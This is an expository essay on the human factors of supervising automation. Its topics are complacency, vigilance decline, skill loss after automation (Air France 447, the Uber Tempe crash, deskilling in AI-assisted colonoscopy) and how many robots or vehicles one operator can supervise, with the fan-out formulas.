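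### Is infrequent checking a mistake?

In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency comes mainly from how people allocate attention, and that laziness or overconfidence explains it poorly. A busy person shifts attention from the automated task to the tasks that must be done by hand. Usually nothing bad happens, which strengthens the habit until a failure interrupts it. They found complacency in experts as well as beginners and concluded that practice alone does not remove it.

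They applied the same explanation to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other information contradicts it. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reviews experiments in which volunteers supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. When the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, between 21 and 75 percent of the volunteers followed it, depending on the experiment. Most of those who followed it had not looked at every reading they needed to check it. Volunteers who had seen the aid fail during training checked more carefully.

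Attention involves more than where people look. In experiments by Manzey and colleagues, some participants opened the readings that contradicted the aid but followed it anyway. Some seemed to discount the evidence, while others apparently looked at it without taking it in. A programmer who scrolls through every line of AI-written code can miss a defect in the same way.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missing a fault does not prove that an operator was complacent. Checking takes attention, so the best strategy is often to check only now and then, and an operator who follows it will miss some faults. A researcher must work out how often the operator should have looked before calling a miss complacency.

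In the experiment with the gauges, a missed fault remained visible for ten seconds, so a participant had to look at least every ten seconds, or 60 times in each block, to catch every one. At the higher reliability, those 60 looks would have found two faults. Looking every 30 seconds would have taken only 20 looks and caught about a third of the faults, which is close to the share the constant group caught. The researchers had told participants to supervise the computer but also to focus on the other two tasks. Missing a fault also had no consequences in the simulation, because the fault corrected itself.

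However, two results are hard to reconcile with a purely rational strategy. Rational participants should have looked more often when the computer missed seven faults per block than when it missed two. And the participants with the alternating computer caught far more faults without doing significantly worse at the joystick or the fuel pumps, so the others could apparently have looked more often without neglecting those tasks. Each constant rate was tested on only about six people, too few to rule out modest differences. The constant group most likely did check too little, though by less than its detection rate suggests.

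The argument also shows why more reliable machines do not remove the problem. If a machine fails once in a thousand hours, almost every check will find nothing, and never looking will seem like the right choice for a very long time. Whether it is right depends on what happens when the machine fails. The participants in the simulation lost nothing, but a driver at 70 miles an hour may have a few seconds to prevent a death.

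### The vigilance decrement

Even people who have nothing else to do become worse at detecting rare events as time passes, an effect researchers call the vigilance decrement. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this decline during the Second World War, because British airmen searching for submarines by radar were missing them late in their watches. He had volunteers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it made a double jump. Their detection rate fell noticeably within the first half hour.

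A driver whose car steers itself, keeps its distance and holds its speed has a similar job. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton tested whether the same decline would appear in these drivers. Volunteers sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watched for hazards that the car could not detect. Their detection rate fell steeply and their reactions slowed as the drive went on. They also reported high workload and stress.

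The researchers then tried to find out whether the cause was too much demand or too little. Sixty licensed drivers passed a stream of cars waiting at junctions and had to press a button when one stuck out into their lane. According to Rice University's *warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019), accuracy fell by 7 to 21 percent over 40 minutes, and even in the first ten minutes it was at best close to 88 percent. The drivers detected fewer hazards when the cars came every two seconds rather than every four, and when they could not predict which side the next car would be on. Greenlee and colleagues took this as evidence of overload. But if the extra work was wearing the drivers out, performance should have declined faster in the harder versions, and the difference was not significant.

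In *Boring but Demanding*, Mishler and Chen report a result that neither underload nor overload predicts well. They showed 117 people a 45-minute video of a drive in a partly automated car and asked them to respond when an oncoming car crossed the centre line. Some participants occasionally had to answer general knowledge questions, others had to answer questions about the road, and the rest had no questions. If underload was the problem, both kinds of question should have helped, especially those about the road; if overload was the problem, both should have made matters worse. The general knowledge questions reduced the decline, but the questions about the road did not help. Mishler and Chen conclude that fatigue and loss of engagement both contribute.

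These simulations are much more artificial than motorway driving. In the experiment with the waiting cars, fog hid each car until it was close and left it visible for only about a third of a second, and about one car in twenty was dangerous. Real drivers have longer to see a hazard but may go months without meeting one. Some evidence from real roads supports the simulations' findings. Drivers' reactions on a detection task deteriorated more over time with partial automation than when they drove by hand. The size of the effect differed between makes of car, so it depends on the design as well as the driver.

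Unlike complacency, a vigilance decrement occurs even in people who are trying to pay attention. The drivers in these experiments were trying to watch the road, and the experimenters had taken away their phones. Someone who has stopped trying will do much worse.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, with a test operator in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its report on the crash in 2019.

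The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason, so they had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The system recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, when it was too late to avoid one. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. The system gave the operator an audible warning 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

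The operator had been streaming a television programme on a phone and repeatedly looked down towards it during the trip. They looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because they were distracted by the phone.

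But the NTSB also blamed Uber for failing to guard against complacency. The company originally put two people in each test car but removed one some months before the crash. It recorded its operators on video but seldom reviewed the recordings. Uber relied on one person to watch a machine that usually worked, at night, on a route the car drove repeatedly. The experiments described above give little reason to expect even a conscientious operator to do this well for long. They don't excuse watching television, because that was a choice rather than a lapse caused by time on watch.

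The warning also came too late to help someone relying on it. When the system was silent, the operator could not tell whether the road was clear or the system had detected something it could not yet identify.

### Hands-free cars and driver monitoring

Uber's operator was an employee trained for the job, but ordinary drivers now do the same task in many private cars. In what the NTSB calls partial driving automation, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver remains responsible for watching the road and detecting hazards. Some systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways, while a camera checks that they are still looking ahead.

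The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two nighttime crashes that killed three people in early 2024. In each, a Mustang Mach-E using Ford's BlueCruise system hit a stationary vehicle at more than 70 miles an hour. Neither the car nor its driver braked or steered away.

In San Antonio, the driver was looking for a charging station on the navigation screen when the car hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane. Another driver, who had avoided the Honda, said that it was hard to see and that its lights were off, but investigators found that at least one tail light was on. In Philadelphia, the driver was drunk, using a phone and travelling at 72 miles an hour through roadworks with a limit of 45. NTSB (2026) concluded that overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes. Alcohol makes the Philadelphia crash weak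 evidence about how sober drivers behave, but the San Antonio crash closely follows the pattern of the complacency experiment, since the driver attended to a task that seemed to need it and left the road to automation that had been handling it.

The camera meant to keep drivers attentive is a kind of alarm, and it can miss a distracted driver or warn an attentive one. Skores (2026) reports in *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* that investigators found the monitoring ineffective because it missed glances away from the road. The San Antonio driver did receive two alerts to watch the road about half a minute before the crash, according to the website CarComplaints in *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*. An alert can make a driver look back at the road briefly without keeping the driver's attention there for the next thirty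 seconds.

Ford replied that the investigation had found no defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. Carmakers generally stress that drivers must be ready to take control at any time, but NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy disputed that drivers are. At the hearing, which the Associated Press covered in *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel*, she said that people using such systems are much more likely than other drivers to look at phones and screens, and that the systems are conveniences that do not improve safety.

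Two crashes cannot show whether hands-free driving is more dangerous than ordinary driving. Dnistran reports in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that Ford's customers reached that total in the autumn of 2026, so fatal crashes are evidently rare. But nobody can calculate a reliable rate of fatal crashes, because American rules do not require these systems to record data in a crash, and manufacturers often cannot tell whether their system was in use. A fair comparison would also need figures for ordinary driving on the same motorways, which are safer than most other roads.

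Some drivers seem to have stopped supervising altogether. *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the US government to act on misuse of Tesla's driver assistance systems. His request cited 43 videos, collected by NBC News, that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. Of these, 17 were from 2026. The videos don't show how common this is, and some of the people may have been pretending. In any genuine cases, the car's monitoring failed to keep the driver awake.

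The NTSB wants Ford and federal regulators to improve driver monitoring to detect distraction more reliably. Stricter monitoring would probably have caught more of the glances in San Antonio. But a camera that warns after every short glance will also warn drivers who are checking a mirror or reading a road sign. The drone pilots responded slowly after false alarms, which suggests that drivers would take such warnings less seriously.

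## The skills operators need and how they lose them

Even a perfect alert only makes the driver look up. The driver still has to see what is wrong, decide what to do, and steer or brake well enough to do it, perhaps after the car has done all the driving for an hour. Pilots and control room staff may have gone months without practising the skills they suddenly need.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why automation tends to leave operators badly prepared for the moments when they matter most. Her examples came mainly from industrial process plants, and some came from aviation. The argument has five steps:

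1. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate, which tend to be the easier ones. The operator keeps the rest.
2. While the machine works, the operator mostly watches it and gets little practice at the job itself.
3. Skill and knowledge fade without practice.
4. The operator has to take over when something has gone wrong, so the plant is likely to need unusual actions.
5. The operator therefore faces the hardest part of the job after very little practice.

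Bainbridge argued that an operator in this position should be more skilled and less busy than average, but is probably neither. A clumsy correction adds work because it has to be corrected too. The operator also can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the original fault or from their own actions. Better machines make the lack of skill worse, because operators who rarely have to step in get little practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

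Some operators seem to have understood the problem. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where the night crew ran the process by hand unless a manager was there to stop them.

The argument applies to some jobs more than others. Bainbridge acknowledged that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice. If a plant can shut itself down cheaply, nobody needs to take it over, but an aircraft in flight can't simply shut down. Some failures develop within seconds, too fast for even a well-practised person, and she thought these required an automatic response. The third step is a claim about memory and skill that needs evidence, and the evidence differs depending on what an operator might lose.

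### Manual skill, knowledge and the working picture

Manual skill is the ability to make the right movement, by the right amount, at the right time. Bainbridge cites studies of operators who had to move a process to a new level. Experienced operators brought the output smoothly to its target with few adjustments, while beginners overshot and made the output swing back and forth around the target. She argues that the timing and size of adjustments suffer most without practice. An expert who has only watched the plant for a long time may therefore handle it like a beginner, though she does not say how long this decline takes.

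Diagnostic knowledge lets the operator work out why the plant is malfunctioning and devise a response when no procedure fits. Bainbridge compared unused knowledge to a school subject that someone passed an exam in and never thought about again. She argued that people acquire diagnostic knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. Many of the operators monitoring automated plants in 1983 had once run them by hand, but their successors would not have that experience.

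Later evidence suggests that pilots lose the knowledge more easily than the manual skill. In 2014 the psychologist Stephen Casner and his colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks. The experiment did not follow pilots over time, so it cannot show whether their knowledge had faded, or how fast.

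The operator also needs a working picture of what the process is doing now, which Bainbridge called working storage. It resembles situation awareness but includes the operator's own predictions and plans. It starts to go out of date as soon as the operator stops following the process, however much experience they have. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. An operator who has to take over from a machine at once has to act without this picture.

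### Taking back control of a car

Drivers usually have only seconds to take over from an automated car. In 2019 Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues published a meta-analysis, which statistically summarised 129 studies of these takeovers. On average, drivers responded in a little under three seconds. A car at 70 miles an hour travels about 85 metres in that time. The averages for different experimental conditions ranged from less than one second to almost twenty.

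Drivers took longer to take over if they were holding a phone or tablet, or doing something else they had to look at. They were faster when the situation was urgent, when the car alerted them with a sound or vibration, and when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment. Because urgency speeds drivers up, a driver who took a long time may have been able to react sooner. But drivers will probably react more slowly on real roads than in experiments, because emergencies are rare and they get less practice.

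These times also measure only the driver's first response, such as braking or turning the wheel, and it may take much longer for the driver to drive normally. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily after taking over.

How well drivers keep track of what is happening around them depends partly on whether they keep watching the road. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe earlier findings on whether drivers do so while using automation as mixed, although some studies found that drivers looked away much more when it was on.

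### The skills that automation adds

Operators of automated systems also need skills that the manual job never required. One is knowing which mode the machine is in, because the same instruction can have different effects in different modes. In January 1992 an Air Inter Airbus descended far too steeply towards Strasbourg and hit a mountain, killing 87 people. Investigators thought the crew had probably entered "33" for a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a mode that treated the number as a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute.

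Operators can learn a machine's modes and limits only if someone tells them these exist. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, give the example of the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The manufacturer had insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no training to fly the MAX, but nobody had told them that it contained software that could push the nose down. More practice on earlier 737s would not have taught them this. Critics have similarly argued that training for American Patriot missile crews taught routine drills and too little about when the system could be wrong.

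Judging when a machine is wrong may be harder than doing the job. Bainbridge pointed out that a computer can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, so nobody can repeat its reasoning in time to check it. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge argued that this is an impossible task if designers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

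This is not always true, because checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. The pilots at Cali could have seen from the map that the beacon was wrong without recalculating their route, though they needed to know where the route line should have gone.

Operators also have to learn to divide their attention between the machine and everything else, which the participants in the complacency experiment did poorly. Bainbridge notes that operators traditionally log the machine's readings to keep their attention on it, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

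### More automation and worse recovery

If Bainbridge is right, the more a machine does, the worse people are likely to perform when it stops. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues tested this idea in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work within a stage, such as analysing information, or also took over later stages, such as choosing an action and carrying it out.

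The experiments measured very different things, so the researchers converted the results of each into rankings. They calculated how closely each ranking followed the degree of automation. A score of +1 means the measure always rose as automation increased, and −1 means it always fell.

| Measure | Experiments | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
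| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation generally improved performance while the automation worked and made recovery worse when it failed. Workload fell with more automation, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The experiments disagreed with one another. Only five of the nine that tested recovery found that recovery got worse with more automation, and two of the twelve that measured workload found that workload rose strongly.

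Onnasch and her colleagues thought the danger was greatest when a system moves from analysing information to choosing the action. Six experiments crossed this boundary, but only two of them, both from the same Berlin laboratory, tested performance after a failure. The score for that performance was −0.90.

In one of the two, Manzey and colleagues had 56 engineering students manage faults in the simulated life-support system. Some worked without help. The others had an aid that diagnosed the fault, one that also listed the necessary actions, or one that carried out the whole repair once the student approved it. The group whose aid carried out the repair had trouble returning to manual work. This supports the broader idea that people should stay involved in the work, but it does not show that the danger begins exactly when a machine starts recommending actions.

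The meta-analysis used rankings, so it shows the direction of the effects but not their size in seconds or errors. Only three of the 18 experiments tested experts, which is one reason to be cautious about applying the results to a working cockpit or control room. Students in a short experiment also have no long-practised skill to lose, so their difficulties are better evidence of people losing track of the system's current state than of the gradual loss of skill that Bainbridge described.

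### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic at night, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigation agency, BEA, recovered the flight recorders from the seabed almost two years later and used them to reconstruct the accident in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet when the captain left the cockpit to rest, leaving two co-pilots. The one flying had 2,936 hours of experience, and the one monitoring had 6,547. About eight minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot and the automatic throttle disconnected. The flight control computers also switched to a backup mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air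 at too steep an angle and lose lift.

The pilots had to take over from the autopilot in turbulence, with unreliable speed readings and the aircraft close to the limits of its safe speed and altitude. It rolled 8 degrees to the right within two seconds, and it responded to roll commands in an unfamiliar way in the backup mode. But the engines were working normally, and the computers would have kept the aircraft nearly level if the pilot had not pulled the nose up or pushed it down. The pilots' first job was to keep the aircraft steady while they identified the failure.

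The pilot flying moved the control stick almost fully from side to side and pulled it back, which raised the nose to 11 degrees in ten seconds. The aircraft began to climb at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. The monitoring pilot said they had lost the speed readings, and he read out messages from a central display, none of which showed that the problem was the airspeed readings. He noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough. After about twelve seconds the monitoring pilot went back to diagnosing the failure and then started calling the captain.

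Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound, and it continued for 54 seconds. The pilot flying applied full power and kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then fell. When the captain returned, a minute and a half after the disconnection, it was descending at about 10,000 feet a minute. The measured speed had become so low that the computers rejected the readings that triggered the stall warning, so the warning stopped while the stall continued. When the pilot later correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

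The first serious failing was in manual skill. BEA called the pilot's movements abrupt and excessive for that altitude, and attributed them partly to surprise. Neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude. Their stall exercises were at about 10,000 feet, where the margins are wider, and they had known the warning was coming. These pilots may never have had the skill they needed, although the accident is often cited as an example of lost skill.

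They also lacked diagnostic knowledge, or could not recall it in time. Both mentioned the problem with the speeds, but neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. They had practised it in a simulator some months earlier, but without the stream of messages they now faced. The pilot flying reduced power at one point and later tried to extend the speedbrakes, so he may have thought the aircraft was going too fast. He may also have taken the aircraft's shaking as a sign of excessive speed. On the A330 this shaking occurs only near a stall, but some of the pilots' training documents also associated it with excessive speed.

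The crew also had lapses of attention. The pilot flying was absorbed in the roll, while the messages distracted the monitoring pilot from the aircraft's climb. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning. Neither pilot mentioned the stall, and BEA could not rule out that they had failed to identify the warning among the other sounds. The captain had missed everything that led up to the fall and had less than three minutes to work out what was happening.

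Lack of skill probably made the attention problem worse. A pilot who could control the roll with little effort would have had more attention left for the nose, the altitude and the warning. Design also contributed, because guidance bars on the pilots' displays disappeared and reappeared, and at times indicated that the pilot should raise the nose.

BEA compared the flight 447 accident with earlier cases in which crews lost their speed readings while cruising. Those crews had not carried out the emergency manoeuvre either, and almost all who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. Crews therefore commonly failed to recall the procedure or believe the warning, usually without crashing. The sustained climb distinguished flight 447 from these cases, so the crew's handling of the aircraft, and their failure to keep watching its effect, mattered more than the missed diagnosis in the first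 minute.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

It is unknown whether using automation reduced the skill of Flight 447's pilots, because nobody had measured how they would have performed without it. A study of colonoscopy made this kind of comparison. In a colonoscopy, doctors examine the bowel with a camera to find and remove adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. A standard measure of their performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

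In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. Because the system was switched off on some days, the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, each with more than 2,000 colonoscopies performed.

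They found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 percent) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 examinations without AI (22.4 percent) afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have differed in unmeasured ways, and the doctors may have been busier. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which could partly reflect unusually good results in the first period. Advanced adenomas matter more for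 cancer, and the number found per examination hardly changed. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

Two other facts make a simple loss of skill less likely. First, doctors using the AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, which was also below the original rate, though not significantly. Something other than working without AI may have lowered both rates. Second, the doctors kept practising, since they did almost half of the later examinations without AI. Bainbridge's explanation depends on practice disappearing, and three months is a short time for people with an average of 27 years' experience to forget how to find a growth. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors relied on the AI too much and became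 less motivated and focused without it. If so, the AI had changed how they paid attention, and their ability may have been intact.

A longer study found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at a single centre from 2021 to 2023, with AI installed in half of the examination rooms. It compared 2,356 examinations with AI with 2,356 similar ones without it. In the examinations without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates improved over time, and those who started with low rates showed no significant change. A commentary, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, described this as reassuring. But the study was observational too, and it excluded examinations by novices, who may be harmed most if AI does the searching while they are still learning.

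If the Polish decline is real, it also affects how researchers should judge the benefits of AI. Randomised trials usually compare examinations with and without AI, and a pooled analysis of 20 such trials found a gain of about 8 percentage points in detection. Some of this gain could come from doctors doing worse without AI than they did before they started using it. A comparison with hospitals that have no AI avoids this problem. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on an American study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies that included 97 such hospitals and still found that AI increased detection by doctors at every level of skill.

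## How many machines one person can supervise

A doctor using one AI system or a pilot using one autopilot can check it whenever the main task allows. An operator supervising several machines has the additional problem that one may need help while the operator is busy with another. Companies have a strong reason to accept this problem. A driverless taxi saves little on wages if it needs its own remote worker, and much of the potential saving comes from having each worker support several vehicles, according to Salvador (2026), in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*.

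### Fan-out

Fan-out, an idea from robotics, is the number of machines one person can keep working at once. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* proposed neglect time as a measure of a robot's autonomy. Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can work acceptably without human attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person must attend to the machine to bring it back to acceptable work. A year later, Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* gave an equation that relates these times to the number of robots.

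Suppose a warehouse robot works for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of the operator's attention. The whole cycle takes 75 seconds. In that time the operator can attend to five robots for 15 seconds each, and return to the first one just as it needs help again. Fan-out is therefore the length of the cycle divided by the interaction time:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

The extra 1 is the robot that the operator is attending to while the others work.

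This result depends on the robots taking perfect turns, which they seldom do. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added the time a machine spends waiting for the operator (WT):

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each robot waits an average of 15 seconds for help, the fan-out falls from 5 to 60/30 + 1, which is 3.

The second formula counts the time a machine spends waiting as time used by the operator. This makes sense when the operator has failed to notice a problem, because no machine gets help during that time. It is less exact when the operator is busy with another machine, because the formula already counts that time as the other machine's interaction time. The formula therefore gives a cautious limit on how many machines one person can supervise, but does not account exactly for the operator's time.

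### Why machines wait

Queues form even when the operator has enough time on average. If two robots stop at the same moment, one has to wait while the operator deals with the other. The table applies standard queueing theory to the warehouse example. It assumes the robots stop independently and that both times vary randomly (exponentially) around their averages of 60 and 15 seconds.

| Robots | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait for help | Average number of robots working |
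|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 7 s | 2.2 |
| 4 | 69% | 12 s | 2.8 |
| 5 | 80% | 19 s | 3.2 |
| 8 | 97% | 49 s | 3.9 |

The operator can restart only one robot every 15 seconds, and each then works for 60 seconds, so on average no more than four robots can be working at once, however many the company buys. Adding three robots to a group of five increases the average number working by less than one.

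Machines also wait because the operator doesn't notice that they need help. Cummings and Mitchell measured both kinds of waiting in a simulation where 12 people each supervised four attack drones. The drones flew planned routes, and operators had to change the plans when circumstances changed. Each person used one of four planning displays, which ranged from a table of times to a system that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Everyone completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 changes of plan and one with 13.

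Machines waited an average of 35 seconds in queues and 264 seconds because the operator had not noticed a problem. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 percent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one, counting the time operators spent working out what to do. Taking the waits into account lowered the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the display, with the smallest reduction for the most automated system.

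One display, meant to reduce operators' workload, highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. Operators who used it became absorbed in fixing predicted problems and overlooked drones that already needed help.

Only three people used each display, so the percentages are rough. Cummings and Mitchell also inferred that operators had missed a problem if they were inactive while it was present. This could have included operators who had seen the problem and were thinking about it without touching the mouse, which would exaggerate the role of late noticing.

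### Why the formula gives an upper limit

Cummings and Mitchell intended their formula to give an upper limit, not to predict how many machines a given person could handle. Measured averages do not show differences between operators or between hours of the day. The formula also assumes that the machines are identical and independent, so it leaves out any work needed to coordinate them.

A person may also misjudge how long a machine can work alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) distinguishes how long a robot can work unaided from how long its operator thinks it can. An operator who underestimates this time interrupts other work to check the robot too early, and one who overestimates it returns too late. In the paper's experiment, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots one person could supervise. The wider the gap between the operator's estimate and the robot's real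 ability, the further the number of robots the operator can supervise falls below the ceiling.

The simple formula also assumes the operator has no other work. If the person in the warehouse has a main task that takes 60 percent of their time, only 40 percent is left for the robots, and the fan-out falls from 5 to 2 even without any waiting. This matters for fighter pilots with drone wingmen and for programmers who run several AI tools alongside their own work.

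In experiments, performance tends to level off as machines are added. Olsen and Wood's volunteers, who assigned goals to simulated search robots, gained little from having more than about eight. *Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues, 2013) describes a pattern in which each added vehicle contributes less, until adding more reduces what the whole group achieves. But *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) found no plateau in some tasks with large swarms of simple robots. When one command moves the whole swarm, an extra robot does not necessarily require another command.

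### Utilisation and the 70 percent threshold

Operator utilisation is the share of time a person spends dealing with something rather than watching for the next event. *Cognitive Limits on Simultaneous Control of Multiple Unmanned Spacecraft*, a review for the US Defense Intelligence Agency, reports that performance in supervisory work generally begins to decline when utilisation reaches around 70 percent. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies with the same result.

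Queues are one likely reason. An operator who is busy 70 percent of the time is occupied when many of the requests arrive and has little time to catch up between them. In the warehouse example, four robots keep the operator busy 69 percent of the time, and doubling the number to eight quadruples the average wait. The operator also needs the remaining 30 percent to look around, plan ahead and notice machines that have not signalled for help.

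The threshold is easy to use, but it is only a rule of thumb. Utilisation counts a minute of routine confirmation the same as a minute of difficult diagnosis. It also counts someone who is only watching as idle, although drivers in the vigilance experiments reported high workload while doing little besides watching. Most of the evidence comes from simulations of similar supervisory jobs.

Robots that learn a task with occasional human help may need a person for only seconds at a time, unlike the continuously directed robots in *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments*. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured one such robot on four tasks and estimated how busy a person would be with ten of them. The most demanding task, which involved a test tube, took 42 seconds of help in 1,365 seconds of work, so ten robots would occupy the person for about 31 percent of the time. For the least demanding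 task, the figure was 8.5 percent. Both figures are far below 70 percent, but they are averages, and the paper notes that they set no limit on how many robots might need help at once or how long they would wait.

### The Tomahawk experiment

In the early 2000s the US Navy was developing a version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight. In the best-known test of how many machines one person can manage, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 of these missiles in simulation. The missiles flew themselves, but the operator had to decide which one to send to each new target. Targets appeared every four minutes at the slower tempo and every two minutes at the faster one.

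*The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) describes an experiment in which operators used two screens, one showing a map of the missiles and targets and the other showing which missiles could reach which targets. An overall performance score combined the speed and accuracy of the operators' decisions. The researchers also sent questions through a chat window, such as which missile could reach a certain target soonest. They measured workload by how long the operators took to answer, and situation awareness by whether they answered correctly.

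People who supervised 16 missiles did significantly worse on three objective measures of performance than those who supervised fewer, and they also had worse situation awareness. Cummings and colleagues report that performance dropped at both tempos. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that 70 percent utilisation was a valid threshold for predicting a marked decline in performance.

The chat window used to measure attention also drew some attention away from the missiles, which complicates the result. The researchers repeatedly told participants that chat was their least important task, but many answered every question before turning to an urgent target. Those who did so tended to have lower overall scores, though the correlation was modest (−0.29) and Cummings called the analysis exploratory. Everyone had the chat window, so it can't by itself explain why people did worse with 16 missiles than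 with 8, but it may have done more harm to people who were already busy. The chat window was also realistic, because Navy ships were using chat in combat by 2003.

Studies of air traffic controllers found a similar decline when controllers handled 17 aircraft rather than 10 or 11. The resemblance is plausible because controllers and missile operators both give occasional instructions to vehicles that someone or something else is steering. Neither comparison shows exactly where the limit is. The missile experiment tested only three numbers of missiles, so performance could have started to fall anywhere between 12 and 16.

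The number of craft one person can supervise depends on the task and the craft, so sixteen is not a general human limit. The Defense Intelligence Agency review puts the maximum at about 16 if the operator only chooses destinations, 7 if the piloting or the mission is moderately complex, and 4 if the craft are complex and differ from one another. Cummings and colleagues also warn that their results are narrow. Their results support the claim that people have a limit even when they do no manual steering, but a designer with a different machine would have to measure the limit again.

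### Robotaxis and delivery drones

Robotaxi companies already operate far above these laboratory figures. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that in February 2026 the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. The fleet had grown to 4,000 by December, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*, but the article doesn't give the number of assistants at that time.

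Unlike the missile operators, Waymo's assistants respond to requests rather than watch the vehicles. A car's software sends a request when it detects uncertainty about how to proceed, and an assistant answers a question or suggests a course of action, which the software can reject. As long as the software detects that it needs help, the assistants don't have to search for cars in trouble, which removes much of the waiting that Cummings and Mitchell found.

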